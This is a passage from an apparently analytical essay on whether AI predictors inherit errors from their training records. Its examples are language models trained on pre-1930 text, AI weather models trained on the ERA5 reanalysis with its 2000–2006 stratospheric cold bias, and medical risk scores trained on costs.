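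When the models wrote their own answers, Talkie did much worse. The base version passed 20.3% of the knowledge and inference questions and the post-trained version 22.6%, while GPT-6 Astra passed 96.1%. Post-training cut Talkie's score on the probability test from 44.0% to 25.1%. For a question with a known old answer and a known correction, it therefore seems best to use the base version and compare the probabilities of the two answers.

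Poor transcription is part of the problem. Levine and colleagues found that models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of old books learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%. Misread digits would especially harm answers to questions about physical constants.

The old texts also disagree with one another, since they span a century or more. Futurism's *New AI Trained Only on Pre-1930 Data* quotes Duvenaud as saying that Talkie can't work out its own cutoff date. If asked for the latest figure, the model might give one from an 1880s encyclopedia, so the tester should put a date in the prompt and check that the model gives the figure current at that date.

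### The number of human chromosomes

In 1923 the zoologist Theophilus Painter reported that human cells have 48 chromosomes, and textbooks repeated the figure for more than 30 years. Joe Hin Tjio and Albert Levan counted 46 in 1956, using better ways of spreading the chromosomes apart.

The old text gave a reader little basis for inferring that humans have 46 chromosomes. Biologists counted crowded chromosomes under a microscope and had no other kind of measurement to check the count against. Painter wrote in 1921 that he found only 46 in his clearest cells, but he settled on 48 after further study, and a reader in 1930 had no good reason to overrule him. An event-and-channel predictor and a record-only predictor would therefore both answer 48. If Talkie answered 46, the most likely explanation would be that later text had leaked into its training data.

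The question of how many chromosomes humans have doesn't suit TypewriterLM, because its training text ends in 1913, when there was no settled figure for it to repeat. In 1912 Hans von Winiwarter reported 47 chromosomes for men and 48 for women, and many earlier counts were near 24.

### The charge of the electron

Robert Millikan measured the electron's charge by timing oil drops as they fell through air and rose in an electric field. In 1913 he published a value of 4.774 × 10⁻¹⁰ electrostatic units, about 0.6% below the modern value of 4.803. His figure for the viscosity of air, which determines how strongly air slows a drop, was about 0.4% too low.

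The speed of a falling drop gives its radius, which is proportional to the square root of the viscosity η. The drag on the drop is proportional to η times the radius, so the calculated charge is proportional to η^(3/2). An error of 0.4% in the viscosity therefore gives

4.803 × 0.996^(3/2) ≈ 4.774.

This is a systematic error. Millikan used the same viscosity for every drop, so timing more drops could not reveal it.

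A measurement that didn't depend on air could reveal the error. In 1928 the Swedish physicist Erik Bäcklin used X-rays to measure the electron's charge and got about 4.79. The method uses a finely ruled grating to measure the X-rays' wavelength, then uses the same X-rays to measure the spacing of atoms in a crystal. The spacing and the crystal's density give the number of atoms in a standard quantity of matter. The charge needed to deposit that many atoms in electrolysis, divided by their number, gives the charge of one electron. Physicists traced the disagreement to the viscosity of air in the 1930s, after Talkie's cutoff.

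The case is much weaker for a model trained on text up to 1913. Other published values for the electron's charge included Max Planck's 4.69, Ernest Rutherford and Hans Geiger's 4.65, and Erich Regener's 4.79. Averaging them would have moved a reader's estimate further from the true value.

Even in 1930, a careful reader might have moved only slightly. Suppose the reader gave Millikan's value an uncertainty of 0.005, which he himself claimed in 1917, and gave the X-ray value an uncertainty of 0.015. Weighting each value by the inverse square of its uncertainty gives

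(9 × 4.774 + 1 × 4.79) / 10 ≈ 4.776.

So an event-and-channel predictor could give an answer that looks like a copy of Millikan's. A better question is whether the true charge is higher or lower than 4.774. The same calculation gives a 63% probability that it is higher. If the reader suspected that Millikan had overlooked something and tripled his uncertainty to 0.015, the probability would rise to about 77%.

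The tester can learn very little from one such question. If a model that weighs the evidence picks the right direction 63% of the time and a record-only predictor does so 50% of the time, the tester needs about 115 independent questions for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the model that weighs the evidence is right 77% of the time, about 25 questions are enough.

### Choosing the questions

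A question is usable only if most texts from before the cutoff repeat an error, the correction appeared only after the cutoff, and separate evidence in the corpus already pointed to the truth, as with the misdated bridge. For the electron's charge, the tester could first check that Talkie gives 4.774 as Millikan's value and about 4.79 as the value from X-rays.

| Question | Cutoff | Record | Truth | Earlier evidence | Use |
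|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human chromosomes | 1930 | 48 | 46 | One early remark, later withdrawn | Detecting leaks |
| Charge of the electron | 1913 | 4.774 | 4.803 | Scattered, mostly too low | None |
| Charge of the electron | 1930 | 4.774 | 4.803 | X-ray value of about 4.79 | Comparing predictors, by direction |

A tester who knows how each dispute ended will tend to pick cases in which the dissenting measurement was right, and a model that always favors the dissenter would then pass. The test therefore also needs disputes in which the established view was right. In 1925, for example, Dayton Miller reported signs of a drift through the aether, contrary to earlier experiments, but physicists later attributed these signs to temperature changes in his apparatus.

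TypewriterLM could be asked about continental drift. Before 1913, geologists commonly explained matching fossils in Africa and South America by a land bridge that had since sunk. The corpus probably also describes the fit of the two coastlines and the evidence that continents are made of lighter rock than the ocean floor, which makes a sunken bridge hard to believe. But the American geologist Frank Taylor had proposed moving continents in 1910. If his paper or a summary of it is in the corpus, the model could answer correctly by copying a rare record.

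No published study seems to have applied such a rule. The nearest proposals test whether a model can make discoveries. Levine and colleagues suggest checking whether a model can arrive at inventions made after its cutoff, such as Igor Sikorsky's helicopter patent of 1935. *GPT-1905* is a model whose training text stops just before Albert Einstein published special relativity. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* goes further by training a model to explain why observations such as the photoelectric effect conflict with the physics of its time. The model scored 0.58 on its evaluation. But the prompts supply the conflicting observations and the task assumes that the old theory fails, so a good score wouldn't show that the model had weighed scattered evidence during training.

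A researcher could also fit a truth probe to an old-text model, which doesn't have today's textbooks to draw on. In the study of a model playing Darwin, those textbooks matched the event on every statement.

### Asking a modern model to answer from the past

It would be much cheaper to tell a modern model to ignore everything after 1930. Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, tested this kind of instruction on three models from 2024 and 2025. On questions directly about later events, the basic instruction succeeded 65–81% of the time. It worked less well when later events affected the answer only indirectly, as the correction to the viscosity of air affects the electron's charge. The table shows how often the models chose the answer that was correct for the cutoff on these indirect questions:

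| Model | Basic instruction | With "Let's think step by step" | After restating the cutoff and recalling relevant facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 39.0% | 32.6% | 58.6% |
| GPT-4o | 50.5% | 25.1% | 66.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.6% | 61.2% | 70.2% |

Reasoning halved GPT-4o's success rate, perhaps because it brought later facts into the text. Asai and colleagues also asked Llama whether each of 900 historical events had ever occurred, with a cutoff set zero to nine years before the event. The best prompt succeeded about 90% of the time, however long the gap. But the right answer was always "No", so a prompt that made the model deny more events would also have scored well.

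A modern model may also know how a scientific dispute ended without being able to judge it. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gave a 20-billion-parameter OpenAI model pairs of competing explanations from three historical disputes and two invented ones, and asked which explanation reinterpreted the earlier theory. The model was right 87% of the time when the theories were named and 48% of the time, about chance, when their names were disguised. Even with disguised names, however, it always chose correctly between Einstein's relativity and Hendrik Lorentz's aether. Five disputes are too few to show much about scientific judgement in general.

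Recent models are far better at imitating old writers. GPT-6 Astra scored highly on *Chronologic* with prompts that specified a date and a kind of source. When Underwood and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the wrong source descriptions, its score on knowledge and inference fell from 93.1% to 85.9%, so the model was using the descriptions. However, the benchmark takes nearly all its right answers from texts of the period, so Talkie would score higher by repeating a mistake in those texts than by correcting it.

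A modern model can therefore supply the half of the comparison about the record. It should answer 48 when asked how many chromosomes a 1930 biology textbook said humans have, and 46 when asked how many they actually have. Both figures are in its training data, so these questions have the same weakness as the ones about knuckle-cracking.

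## Weather and health predictors checked against a second measurement

A language model's training data often contain both an error and its correction, so a tester can't easily tell which record an answer came from. Weather models and medical risk scores are easier to test because their developers train them to predict one particular record, and a second instrument has often measured the same event. A tester can compare the predictor's output with both measurements. If its errors match those in the training record, it probably learned them from that record.

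### How a reconstruction of past weather becomes a training target

Most AI weather forecasters learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of the world's weather since 1940 by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). ERA5 is a *reanalysis*, a record that blends past observations with a physical model of the atmosphere. The software makes a short forecast, corrects it with observations, and repeats this every 12 hours. For a single temperature, the correction works roughly like this:

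analysis = forecast + w × (observation − forecast), with w = σf² / (σf² + σo²),

where σf and σo are the typical errors that the designers assume for the forecast and the observation. Suppose the forecast is 1 °C too cold and the observation is accurate. With w = 0.8 the analysis is still 0.2 °C too cold, and with w = 0.5 it is 0.5 °C too cold. Where there are no observations, the whole error remains.

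The physical model is therefore part of ERA5's recording channel. In *The Rise of AI in Weather and Climate Information*, Mozaffari, Duarte and colleagues (2026) call an AI forecaster trained on such data a "model-of-a-model". They note that ERA5's rainfall comes mostly from the physical model, and that reanalyses show parts of the Amazon drying out although observations do not.

An AI forecaster receives the ERA5 weather at one moment and learns to output the ERA5 weather some hours later. Developers often penalise the squared error, which is lowest when

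forecast = expected weather + expected error in ERA5.

If ERA5 is predictably 1 °C too cold somewhere, training on it rewards forecasts that are 1 °C too cold there, as with the faulty weather station's log.

### Forecasts scored against weather stations

Gupta, Sheshadri and Suri (2025), in *MAUSAM*, compared forecasts from seven AI models with 2022 readings from 458 Indian weather stations. For temperature and wind, average errors were 15–45% larger when measured against the stations than against ERA5. For forecasts 15 days ahead, the researchers estimated the difference at about a factor of two.

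Most of the models came closest to the record they were trained on. Aurora, whose training data included 16 sources, matched ECMWF's operational forecasts better than it matched ERA5. GraphCast also came closest to those forecasts when predicting more than one day ahead, probably because its developers had fine-tuned it on them.

But some of the larger error against stations comes from comparing an area with a single point, rather than being inherited. Jin, Weyn and colleagues (2024) point out in *WeatherReal*, an earlier benchmark based on station readings, that ERA5 gives averages over grid cells about 30 km wide, while a station measures one spot. A station 500 m above the average height of its cell will typically be about 3 °C colder than the cell, so a forecast that is right about the cell could still look wrong at the station.

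The tester can split the error into two parts:

forecast − station = (forecast − ERA5) + (ERA5 − station).

The second part contains ERA5's own errors, the effect of the station's height and the faults of its instruments. Those faults may be large for rain. Gupta and colleagues found that the forecasters predicted slightly more rain than India's gauges recorded, and suspect the gauges read too low because of wind, splashing and gaps in coverage.

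### Seven cold years in the stratosphere

A fault with known dates makes the comparison easier, because a station's height doesn't change when the fault begins or ends. ERA5 has such a fault in the lower stratosphere, which starts roughly 10 km up. Simmons, Soci and colleagues (2020) report in *Global stratospheric temperature bias and other stratospheric aspects of ERA5 and ERA5.1* that ERA5 is clearly too cold there from 2000 to 2006.

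ECMWF's physical model was too cold at those heights. From 2000, ERA5 used new settings that gave balloon soundings less weight and applied their corrections over shorter distances. In one comparison over the tropical Pacific, a temperature correction faded over about 260 km under the new settings and 425 km under the old ones. The soundings could no longer correct the analysis to the right temperature.

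The satellite data could not do so either. ERA5 continually estimates the error of each satellite instrument, and with the balloons' influence reduced, it did this largely by comparing the satellites with its own model, which was too cold. The satellites therefore appeared to read too warm, and ERA5 wrongly adjusted their readings downwards. Like an event-and-channel predictor, ERA5 estimates both the event and the errors of its instruments, but here it attributed the error to the wrong part of the channel. The fault shrank in 2006, when enough measurements became available from a method that infers temperature from how navigation satellites' signals bend.

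ECMWF then reprocessed the seven years with the old settings and published the result as ERA5.1, which fits the balloon soundings much better. A tester therefore has a faulty record, a corrected one and the soundings for the same dates.

No published study seems to have used them to test whether AI forecasters reproduce the fault. Tao, Xie and colleagues (2025) came closest in *Efficient Generative AI Boosts Probabilistic Forecasting of Sudden Stratospheric Warmings*. They trained their forecaster once on ERA5 and once with ERA5.1 replacing the faulty years, then compared its forecasts of 18 breakdowns of the winds around the North Pole. The corrected data changed some forecasts, often towards stronger winds, but did not make them more accurate overall.

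This is weak evidence about inherited error, because the researchers scored winds at a height where ERA5 and ERA5.1 almost completely agree, so the comparison contained hardly any cases where the two diverge. Tao and colleagues also warn that the training data included only 21–23 such breakdowns, so small changes in the data could alter the forecasts.

Other developers have avoided the faulty data. In *AIFS-SUBS*, Schloer, Tietsche and colleagues (2026) at ECMWF replaced the upper levels with ERA5.1 before training. They call the fault a warm bias, but the memorandum by Simmons and colleagues shows that it is cold in the lower stratosphere and warm only higher up. The version of the climate model ACE2 described in *Benchmarking Regional Thermodynamic Trends in an AI emulator* (2025) has a gap in its training data from 1996 to 2010, so it can't have learned the fault and is a useful control.

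*AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of eight AI climate models, offers a better opportunity. Its rules called for training on ERA5 from 1979 to 2014, including the faulty years. The models then simulated 1979–2024 from sea temperatures and sea ice. Their outputs are public, and the requested temperatures include two levels at which ERA5 was too cold. But Henn and colleagues scored the models against ERA5, so they would have penalized a model for giving the correct temperature for 2003.

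The organisers left carbon dioxide out of the inputs because a model can infer the date from its steady rise, and so learn when particular events happened. Knowing the date would also let a model learn when ERA5's fault began and ended. A model that could not infer the date would do best to spread the fault over the whole period. If ERA5 were 1 °C too cold in seven of the 36 training years, the model would be about 0.19 °C too cold in every year. In practice, a model may be able to infer the year from the sea temperatures.

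### Separating inherited errors from a model's own

AI climate models also make errors of their own in the stratosphere. *LUCIE-3D* (2025) attributes its model's errors near the equator mainly to the model's failure to simulate a regular reversal of the winds there. A model that is too cold in 2003 may therefore not have inherited the fault.

To separate the two, a tester could train the same network on both versions of the data and calculate

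share inherited = (output after ERA5 − output after ERA5.1) / (ERA5 − ERA5.1).

Suppose ERA5 is 1 °C colder than ERA5.1 in a certain month, and the network is 0.9 °C too cold after training on ERA5 but 0.4 °C too cold after training on ERA5.1. The network then inherits 0.5 °C of the 1 °C difference, or 50%, and the remaining 0.4 °C is its own error. Several training runs on each version would show how much of the 0.5 °C is due to chance.

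If the network is a forecaster, both copies should start from the ERA5.1 weather. If they started from ERA5, even a perfect forecaster's first forecasts would be too cold, because its starting atmosphere would be too cold.

### Medical costs as a record of illness

The best-known check of this kind in health care is *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019). They studied a commercial score that helped a large US hospital choose patients for a programme of extra care. The programme was meant for the sickest patients, but the developers had trained the score to predict medical costs. Here the event is a patient's illness, and the record is the cost of their care.

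The researchers compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients with a count of each patient's chronic illnesses. At the score for automatic selection into the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8. The score predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so a check against costs would have missed the problem. But Black patients cost about $1,800 less per year than White patients with the same number of illnesses, partly because they had less access to care. Removing the disparity would have raised the proportion of automatically selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

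Obermeyer and colleagues then trained new scores on the same kind of patient data, changing only the target:

| Target of the score | Black patients among the top 3% of scores |
|---|---|
| Total medical costs | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs, such as emergency visits | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic illnesses | 26.7% |

The patient data therefore contained information about illness that a score trained on costs did not output. This doesn't show that the original score had an internal estimate of illness, because the new scores learned their estimates from a different target. The researchers also worked with the score's manufacturer on a target that combined health and cost. Training on this target reduced the excess illness among Black patients with the same score by 84% in national data for 3.7 million patients.

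Pierson, Cutler and colleagues (2021), in *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations*, trained a network on knee X-rays to predict the pain patients reported rather than the grades radiologists gave. The grades accounted for 9% of the difference in pain between Black patients and others, while the network's predictions accounted for 43%. The X-rays showed causes of pain that the grades left out.

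*Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement* (Sjoding et al., 2020) compares two physical measurements of blood oxygen. A pulse oximeter estimates it by shining light through a finger, and a sample from an artery measures it directly. When the oximeter showed a seemingly safe 92–96%, the blood sample was below 88% in 11.7% of tests on Black patients and 3.6% of tests on White patients. A predictor trained on oximeter readings would probably reproduce this error, and blood samples could reveal it.

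### When the second instrument shares the fault

Two thermometers that both read 2 °C too high will agree, so comparing them doesn't reveal the error. The count of chronic illnesses may likewise share an error with the costs, because poor access to care lowers spending and doctors can't diagnose patients they never see. If so, the real difference in illness was probably larger than the recorded 4.8 against 3.8. Mozaffari and colleagues list other faults in health records, including uneven testing, changing disease definitions and a focus on people who are easy to reach.

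Weather measurements can also depend on one another. WeatherReal removes some suspicious station readings by comparing them with ERA5, so it could discard correct readings when ERA5 is wrong. This risk is limited because the method allows for each station's usual difference from ERA5 and removes only isolated extremes. It would therefore keep station readings that reveal a constant error in ERA5, but might remove those that reveal a brief one.

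A forecaster's measured error also depends on which analysis supplies its starting weather. In *Domain-Adaptive Data Assimilation for Global AI Weather Forecasting*, Seo, Brenowitz and colleagues (2026) generally found larger errors when they started AI forecasters from other analyses than from ERA5. They caution that this doesn't mean ERA5 is more accurate, since the forecasters had learned mainly from ERA5. The forecasts were also scored against ERA5. Their remedy adjusts the starting weather to fit real observations, but it compares the two through a network that has learned how ERA5 relates to observations. If ERA5 were always 1 °C colder than the thermometers, the network could learn that offset, and the observations would no longer reveal it.

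A third instrument can help with random errors. If x, y and z measure the same event, and their errors are unrelated and average zero, then

average of (x − y)(x − z) = variance of the error in x.

A tester could use this formula to estimate ERA5's random error by comparing it with a station and a satellite whose data ERA5 did not use. An AI forecaster trained on ERA5 would be a poor choice for z, because it may share ERA5's errors and so make ERA5 look too accurate. The formula also can't detect a systematic error common to all three datasets.

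### Applying the check to language models

The same comparison works for a language model that predicts a log or a published statistic. A tester can train one copy on the original records and another on the corrected records, then compare their outputs with a measurement absent from both copies' training data. Keeping the second measurement out of the training data is much harder for a large existing model. A model that correctly describes ERA5's temperatures for 2003 as too cold may have learned this from the ECMWF memorandum.

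A weather forecaster gives only one temperature for each place and time, so the tester can't ask it separately for the true temperature and the logged one, as one can with a language model. The medical score likewise outputs only a predicted cost. Inherited error in the output is therefore consistent with both a record-only predictor and an event-and-channel predictor.

Developers could give a forecasting model a second output that predicts station readings. Jin and colleagues describe MetNet-3, which already learns from both an analysis and station readings. To test a model already trained on ERA5, a researcher could keep its network fixed, train a new output on readings from some stations, and test it on stations elsewhere. If the new output is more accurate than a simple correction, such as adding the average difference between stations and ERA5 to the original forecast, the network's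 internal activity contains information about the local weather that its ERA5 forecast leaves out.
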